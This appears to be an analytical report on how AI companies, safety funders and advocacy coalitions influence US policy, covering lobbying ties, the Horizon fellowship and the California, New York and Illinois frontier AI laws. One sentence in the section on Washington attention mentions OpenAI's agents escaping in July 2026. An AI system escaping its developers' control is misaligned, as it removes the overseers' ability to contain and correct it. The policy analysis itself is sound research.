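Competing AI companies cooperate through trade associations. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 people lobbying on AI in 2025, more than any single company. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition. The newer AI Infrastructure Coalition includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil, the power company Duke Energy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. This range of industries may impress legislators, but the membership would score 0 on the diversity measure used in the study of Californian bills, which treats all businesses as one type.

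Competition law may limit how closely rivals work together. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to deal with governments on AI policy, though it did not plan to lobby. In 2026 OpenAI was lobbying for antitrust protection so competitors could exchange information.

Shared investors are another link. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI and is the main funder of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes state AI laws, as WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) explains. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of the network's largest donors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the network, although both OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of the groups linked to them.

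The people who run these campaigns often know each other from earlier jobs. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces many of them to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. One of the firm's founders runs Leading the Future with a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. A former vice president runs Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, and another former executive lobbies for Andreessen Horowitz. The industry coalition, like the safety coalition, therefore has a small, close-knit core. Its members had already worked together when the campaign began, which may have saved them time in building trust.

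Several of these people have links to the White House. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has advised President Trump, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports the president. David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in the defence company Anduril alongside 1789 Capital, which Donald Trump Jr. helps to lead.

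Ties to officials may be worth more to a company when the government decides case by case. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) cites the Financial Times, which quoted technology policy analyst Gregory Allen as saying that even written policy often looks like a letter to one company, with no consistent rule for all. In that case, a company may gain more from its own contacts than from a trade association. Anthropic has hired several outside lobbying firms since late 2025, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. Hiring Ballard is a clear case of paying for a connection, though it doesn't show that the connection changed any decision.

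No study seems to have mapped AI lobbying ties directly, although one may exist in a specialist journal. The closest work is journalism such as Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), which describes a new centre of power made up of rich companies, lobbyists and political money.

Researchers could build a rough map of the ties between organizations by tracking lobbyists who work for several clients. Tanglis and O'Grady's figures work out to 1.7 AI clients per lobbyist in 2025, up from 1.3 in 2022, so clients are sharing lobbyists more often. One firm, BGR Group, represents both Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. But a lobbyist may keep two clients' plans separate, and allies may speak every day without sharing a lobbyist, so a good map would also need interviews about who planned what with whom.

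### Where the coalitions divide

Business interests split the industry on some questions. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has met Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on exports of Nvidia's powerful chips to China. Nvidia would lose sales under such a ban. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported state laws in New York and California.

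Members of the safety coalition disagree about how much to ask for. PauseAI US wants an international treaty banning AI that surpasses humans until developers can keep it under control. The Secure AI Project works on narrower bills in state legislatures. Some people in the movement also suspect that large funders with personal or financial links to Anthropic are reluctant to pay for campaigns against AI companies. Others think the funders trust some of the companies to act responsibly, and grant records don't show which explanation is right.

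Anthropic has ties to both coalitions. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It also develops frontier AI, belongs to the same trade groups as OpenAI, and joined OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI in a White House agreement on self-regulation in September. It could act as a broker because it can learn early what both safety groups and other developers would accept.

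Research on political elites has suggested that brokers who commit their own money can lose the trust of both sides, and Anthropic has critics on each. Sacks accused it of spreading fear to obtain rules that suit its own business. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Both critics had other reasons too, since Sacks opposed strict regulation whoever proposed it, and the statement's organisers objected to Anthropic's efforts to build AI that can improve itself.

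A company's employees may also disagree with its lobbyists. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Many of them probably had no earlier ties to any safety group. They could still be valuable allies, because they know how the companies work and legislators can't easily dismiss them as outsiders. But signing takes a minute, so the letter doesn't show how many of them would testify, donate or risk their jobs.

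The November statement is an even clearer example of why signatures are weak evidence of a coalition. Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, two groups that want opposite things from almost every AI bill.

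## Influence through expertise and placed staff

A long list of signatures may persuade a legislator that AI matters, but to write a bill she needs people who understand the technology, and few of them work for Congress. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says he often gets requests from congressional aides whose bosses want to do something on AI but have given them no other direction.

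An adviser whom a legislative aide trusts can have a large effect before any bill exists, because different descriptions of the problem favour different laws. A safety researcher might tell the aide that companies could lose control of their systems, which favours testing or licences. A civil rights lawyer might instead mention biased hiring software, and a chipmaker might mention the danger of falling behind China.

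Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice on technology. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year at the end. Congress closed it in 1995 during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it. Congress's audit office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, but one expert on Congress told Transformer that this was only "better than nothing". Companies, think tanks and outside fellowships supply much of the remaining advice.

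Ahmed and colleagues applied the political science term "epistemic community" to AI safety. Peter Haas defined this in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Haas thought governments turn to such networks for advice when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. In his study of pollution in the Mediterranean, ecologists and like-minded officials gained influence inside governments and steered them towards stricter rules.

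An advocacy coalition can include anyone who shares its beliefs, but an epistemic community depends on other people accepting its expertise. AI safety researchers only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They share beliefs and goals, but many scholars of AI ethics deny that AI safety researchers have identified the most important risks.

### The Horizon fellowship in 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced how safety funders helped place experts inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, finds technology specialists jobs in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 law allows. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Most of the foundation's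 money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

By autumn 2023 the programme was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state, on two congressional committees that handle AI, and at think tanks.

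The foundation spent far more on the think tanks themselves. It gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity. In an April 2023 email, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the proposal off the public internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished. After Alstott and others testified that September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had confirmed his fear that AI was "a very dangerous development".

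Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows could be writing laws in which their funders had an interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and one of the foundation's officials sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source.

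Open Philanthropy replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work, that its official had no financial stake in Anthropic, and that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. That defence is weakened a little by a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview.

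Other critics were more concerned about Congress's priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said legislators might deal with AI only once before losing interest.

Raji also expected licences to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy disagreed, arguing that rules for frontier AI would impose costs on the richest companies and spare the rest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

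There is little evidence of what the fellows changed, and Congress has not passed a licensing law. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. But one senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a law about semiconductors and research.

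### The programme in 2026

Horizon has since grown a great deal. In a job notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and announced 35 more for 2026, its largest cohort. It is now recruiting for 2027, and its call for applicants states that over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). In July 2026 Horizon also advertised a faster programme that sends experienced people to work on AI security in the executive branch. Senior fellows in that programme earn at least $250,000 (Ogar, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, 2026).

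The main programme is cheap compared with corporate lobbying. A mid-level fellow in the 2027 cohort will receive $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, so 35 of them would cost about $5.3 million. Six AI companies together spent more than that on federal lobbying in an average month in early 2026. If a government office later hires the fellow, taxpayers pay the salary and the network keeps a contact in that office.

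Horizon also has more donors than before. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on other donors' money. The filings therefore don't show how much Horizon still depends on its original donors, a question Zwetsloot didn't answer in 2023.

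In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine of the fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It linked some of them to limits on chip exports to China, a policy that many in the effective altruism movement support. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

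Banks's office didn't say whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks may have wanted the bill anyway. Someone close to Horizon told the paper that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

The fellows' influence is even harder to measure because they choose which offices to approach, and an office that wants an AI specialist probably already plans to work on AI. Hall and Deardorff would call the fellow a legislative subsidy, meaning help for legislators in pursuing goals they already have.

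Groups other than safety funders also use this method. TechCongress, an older non-profit, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 more for 2026. Hammond's think tank trains conservative policy staff and helps run trips for senior policymakers to hear from AI companies in San Francisco. Victoria Houed, a former TechCongress fellow, told Roll Call that rank and committee seats counted for more in Congress than good ideas. A well-informed aide to a junior member may therefore achieve very little.

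### How industry supplies advice

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society how AI companies influence US policy. Their paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, lists 15 mechanisms. They were studying regulatory capture, which they defined as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company that persuades legislators to pass a good law has influenced them but not captured them.

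| Type of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Taking part in policymaking | Advocacy; procedural obstruction |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management, such as withholding facts; information overload |
| Culture | Shared group identity; relationship networks; high status |
| Intermediaries | Capture of academics; capture of private regulators such as auditors; capture of the media; public relations |

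Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in ten and information management in nine. The counts reflect what worried these experts before the AI super PACs existed and don't show which mechanisms work best. Nobody in the sample was from industry.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for something like agenda-setting in six Senate hearings on "Oversight of AI" from 2023 and 2024. A subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal heard 21 witnesses over 15 hours. Leach sorted short passages of testimony into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead to protect American values. For example, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't.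 At the next hearing, Blumenthal named curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the total of 21. At the first five hearings, eight of the 17 witnesses worked for technology companies. Two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, were academics whom Leach counted under both academia and industry. The last hearing covered insiders' perspectives, and its witnesses included critics who had left the industry.

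Safety advocates had good access to these hearings too. The only witnesses at the second were Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two professors, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal told them a pause wasn't going to happen because companies were in a "gold rush". Leach argues that senators who thought AI inevitable stopped considering ways to slow it or to limit the companies' power. Yet Blumenthal proposed licensing the same year, so the belief didn't rule out strict regulation. Leach's method also can't show where senators got their ideas, and some may have praised American innovation for decades.

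Federal agencies take advice more formally, and usually have to publish a draft rule and consider written comments before issuing it. Scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for signs of this in 40 AI consultations by ten agencies, which drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed very short comments, mass campaigns and unreadable files, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

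Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with about nine for a civil society group and ten for a university. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

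Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and their associations make the legal ones. If so, companies benefit from cohesion in a way that counting each company's own citations would not show.

A company may also need fewer citations, because regulators already see it as the authority on its own products and it can make its case in private meetings. A long list of sources also doesn't show that a commenter is impartial. The study's title comes from Roger Pielke's distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow the choice to the policy they favour, and "honest brokers", who lay out more options. ("Broker" here doesn't mean someone who links unconnected groups.) A campaigner could cite fifty papers that all support one policy, and the data don't record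 which policies each comment supported.

The study didn't examine whether agencies followed the advice. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments they reject, probably to protect a rule in court.

### Attention without rules?

In the thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) compared the AI safety movement's record in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that it had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country. The movement had many features of an epistemic community, but both governments put great-power competition first. American officials were receptive under President Biden, until political divisions and pressure to deregulate prevailed. China's government backed principles of AI ethics and gave experts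 a role in its institutions, but gave priority to ideological conformity and national security.

Because both countries are in the same race, the comparison can't show how the movement would have fared without the race. The American half also has a simpler explanation in the change of president. In October 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that RAND's work had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. President Biden then signed an order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If Matheny was right, the safety network did win rules, but its influence depended on one ally staying in office.

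Early evidence from Congress fits the claim better. Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the letter calling for a pause made headlines but did not slow AI. A bipartisan Senate group's plan for AI policy focused on innovation, though it included a section on safeguards.

Chinese experts have gained more of a hearing since. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community viewed safety. In February 2025, China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes while still investing heavily in AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel" for the two countries. Countries can evidently build some safety institutions despite their rivalry, though this is much easier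 than setting binding limits on developers.

In Washington, attention rose sharply in 2026. According to thezvi, Representative Greg Casar had already been convinced of AI's danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by Nate Soares, and was ready to react when OpenAI's agents escaped in July. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in September House members from both parties urged their leaders to advance AI guardrails before "true catastrophes occur". They were still asking for a bill to move, so the claim that the network had won attention but no lasting law was still roughly right at the federal level, though it is wrong about the states, some of which have passed laws on frontier AI.

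### Public service or capture?

The network's defenders can point out that Congress gave up its own technical advisers and can't match AI companies' salaries. Philanthropists paid for the experts, but legislators of both parties chose to host them, and the experts answered to those legislators. Without these experts, congressional offices would depend more on company briefings. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day employ enough specialists to make fellowships unnecessary. Defenders can also argue that the incidents of 2026 show the early warnings were useful.

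Critics say a small group of donors decides which dangers Washington hears about. Donors can have this influence even if the fellows they fund don't share their beliefs, because paying for AI and biosecurity specialists directs effort towards those subjects. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extends the charge to other organisations that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks accused Open Philanthropy of spreading "propaganda money" and cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap provides almost no evidence about the effect of grants.

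The accusation is now used in political attacks. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics say these attacks distract from the public's own growing concern. Horizon has nevertheless continued to expand under the same administration, and some of its former fellows work at the State Department and the Department of War.

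Whether any of this meets Wei and colleagues' definition of capture depends partly on whether a foundation with ties to AI companies belongs to the industry. Stretton treated it as part of the industry. The definition also requires a harmful outcome, and the licensing law that Raji feared never passed. Export controls are harder to classify because they hurt Nvidia and have Anthropic's support, but many people with no stake in either company want them for security reasons.

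Whether people see the network as an early warning system or a well-funded distraction depends largely on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Studying the network could show how much the fellows affect their offices' work, though it can't settle that question. Most Horizon fellows receive several job offers, so every year some offices want a fellow and don't get one. Researchers could compare the bills and letters those offices produce with those of similar offices that got the fellow they wanted.

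## State laws on frontier AI, from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Among states with frontier AI laws, California offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of why such bills succeed or fail. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. The author, governor and majority party were the same both times, so something else must explain the different results, but several other things changed at once, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

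### SB 1047

According to a New York Times account quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. California bills have sponsors, outside organisations that help write and promote them. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group.

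*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood that June. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, about ten times as many as any model then in existence. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required independent audits, created a state office to oversee developers, and made cloud computing companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

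The committee listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents. Most supporters were AI safety groups, small technology companies or investors, though they also included the service workers' union SEIU California. The opponents were mainly business associations, some with little obvious connection to frontier AI, such as associations of land title companies, fuel retailers and traffic barrier suppliers. San Francisco Public Press reported that, by the end, 165 companies and organisations had registered against the bill.

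Large AI companies were nearly united against SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment described how Google, Meta and OpenAI mobilised against it, and Ghaffary (2024) found that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* noted that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to an association that did. But a company may not have agreed with its association, and Anthropic warmed to the bill after Wiener amended it.

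The August 2024 amendments were substantial. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them from the sponsors' side. Wiener dropped the new oversight office, removed the threat of perjury charges, and limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. A few changes made the bill stricter, such as binding rules for auditors and a duty to publish safety plans.

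The concessions did not satisfy the main business lobby, the California Chamber of Commerce, which told legislators about a week later in its *FLOOR ALERT* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The legislature passed it anyway, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to FastDemocracy. Newsom then vetoed it, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

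### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, most of the report's recommendations resembled what Newsom had vetoed, but the report hardly discussed companies' legal liability.

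Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and it was at its strongest in July. He then weakened it in two rounds of amendments, on 29 August and 5 September. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, lists the cuts, including these:

- the bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- the main duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million;
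- the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers;
- the attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covered.

Developers also no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, unless the theft had caused death or injury. One change favored the safety coalition by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

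It is hard to say who obtained each cut. When reporters asked who had requested individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer. His communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener negotiated with the trade association TechNet. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, one of the sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

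In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal standard if it is at least as strict as SB 53. OpenAI got part of what it wanted and welcomed the law as a step towards "harmonization with the federal government". Trade associations had also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, but did not get it.

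| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
| Registered supporters | 39 in June 2024 | 54 in September 2025 |
| Registered opponents | 19 in June 2024, later 165 | 5, plus 4 that wanted amendments |
| Before training | Safety plan, protection against theft, ability to shut down | No specific duties |
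| Before release | Assess risks; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
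| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 57–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The difference in penalties grows with the model's training cost. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, a first violation of SB 1047 could have brought a $100 million penalty, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Both bills passed the legislature comfortably, so the comparison is between two decisions by one governor. Gaining more supporters in the legislature between 2024 and 2025 would have done little for a coalition, because it already had the votes.

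Spending doesn't explain Newsom's change of mind well. CalMatters reported in *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) that Google's state lobbying fell from about $10 million in 2024 to $3.5 million in 2025. But the 2024 total also covered a fight over a bill to fund journalism, and Google's disclosures don't break down its spending by bill. Meta spent a record $4.6 million on lobbying in 2025 and put $20 million into a new committee to elect candidates who favour fewer AI rules. TechEquity, a non-profit that supported SB 53, spent less than $200,000 on state advocacy that year. Newsom signed SB 53 when the industry had far more money than its opponents and was preparing to spend more.

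Some donations also came too late to change votes on SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) found that Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on a single day, two weeks after the legislature had finished voting on the bill. The money may have bought goodwill for later bills.

The industry was less united in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Google took no public position. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, now asked for amendments and thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". Government Technology named Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents, whereas KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Meta calling the law "a positive step". Both accounts could be right, because Meta made that statement after the signing,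 when a company has good reason to sound friendly.

A divided industry lost to a coalition that had stayed together, which is consistent with the cohesion account, but the weaker bill probably helped to divide the industry. Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, and it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. If Wiener had brought back SB 1047 unchanged, the companies would have had much the same reasons to oppose it together.

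The safety coalition also became broader. Its 54 registered supporters (the list has 56 entries but names Encode three times) included about ten organisations focused on children or young people, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, and three labour organisations, up from one. KQED reported that Encode helped organise a joint letter to Newsom from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups. As a youth-led group that works on catastrophic risk, Encode was well placed to act as a broker between the two kinds of group.

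Only ten of the 54 appear on the committee's list of SB 1047 supporters from June 2024. The study of more than 30,000 Californian bills suggested that large, mixed coalitions do best when their members have worked together before, and most members of this coalition had little shared history on Wiener's bills. But two of the three sponsors were the same, and Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for its third sponsor, had since moved to Encode. A small, stable core with many looser partners may have been enough.

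However, the June list understates how broad the earlier coalition became. Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors had joined the campaign for SB 1047 before the veto, and Transformer described the bill as having wide public support. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought SB 53 had broader support, but the gap was smaller than it appears from the registered lists.

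The experts' report gave Newsom a reason to change his position. He had commissioned it, so he could present SB 53 as his own policy when he signed it. The report was also harder to dismiss because its leaders included a critic of the first bill. It had less effect on the law's contents. The experts recommended independent evaluation, but the audit requirement was dropped from the bill. They also warned against using company size to decide which companies to cover, but the final law uses revenue to decide which companies have its main duties.

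Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that his veto message for SB 1047 gave an incomplete account of his reasons. He had rejected SB 1047 for overlooking small but dangerous models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. The law partly answers his objection by having the state's technology department recommend new definitions every year. Its biggest differences from SB 1047 are that it did not create new liability, restrict the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down.

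The best explanation for the signature is therefore that Wiener's coalition asked for much less, and the report made signing easier. The resource account explains the coalition's concessions better than it explains the signature, because the audits, the larger fines and the lower revenue threshold all disappeared during talks that included well-funded companies. Even that is uncertain, since Newsom might have insisted on the same cuts without any lobbying.

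The failed campaign for SB 1047 may also have contributed to the later success. SB 53 followed an expert report that probably would not have existed without SB 1047 and its veto. A study that stopped at the end of 2024 would have recorded a complete loss for the coalition and missed its partial win the following year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill with Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill had withstood lobbying better than California's. The New York bill set fines of up to $30 million and let state officials inspect most of what companies removed from their published safety plans.

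Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, which gives the governor another chance to negotiate the text. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the texts, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the new maximum fine for a first violation.

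| Provision | Earlier text | Final text | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Industry, especially smaller developers |
| Smaller models trained on the output of larger ones | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | Industry |
| Independent audits | Required | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Industry |
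| Whistleblower protection | Included | Removed | Industry |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | Industry |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Safety coalition |
| Deaths that count as a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 | Safety coalition |
| Loss of control over a model | Not listed as a separate risk | Included | Safety coalition |

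Some of the cuts may have come before Hochul's negotiations. CSIS reports that the audit requirement was in the first version of the bill and met fierce opposition. The California committee said the bill that had passed included the whistleblower protections, but linked to an earlier version.

Comparing the text the legislature passed with the final law can also exaggerate the industry's influence. On the same 0-to-10 scale of strictness, suppose the bill's sponsors want 9, the legislature passes a text at 7, and a veto would leave the state at 0. The governor prefers 5 and can insist on it, because the sponsors would rather accept 5 than get 0. If lobbying moves her preference from 5 to 4, the law will end up three points weaker than the text that passed, but lobbying accounts for only one of those points. The other two come from her own views and her veto power.

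SB 53 had also changed what counted as a reasonable compromise, because New York could now copy California's threshold and spare companies from following two sets of definitions. CSIS points out that state lawmakers coordinated their work and that many of the same companies and campaign groups, some with the same funders, took part in several places. This gives the cohesion account limited support. Ties across states can spread a successful text quickly, but in New York they helped to spread a weaker one. The two states also can't count as independent tests, since the result in California affected the result in New York.

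Safety advocates still kept more of what they wanted in New York than in California. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents, while California gives them 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028, the same year as in the June 2024 version of SB 1047. Its other duties resemble those in the California and New York laws. Companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

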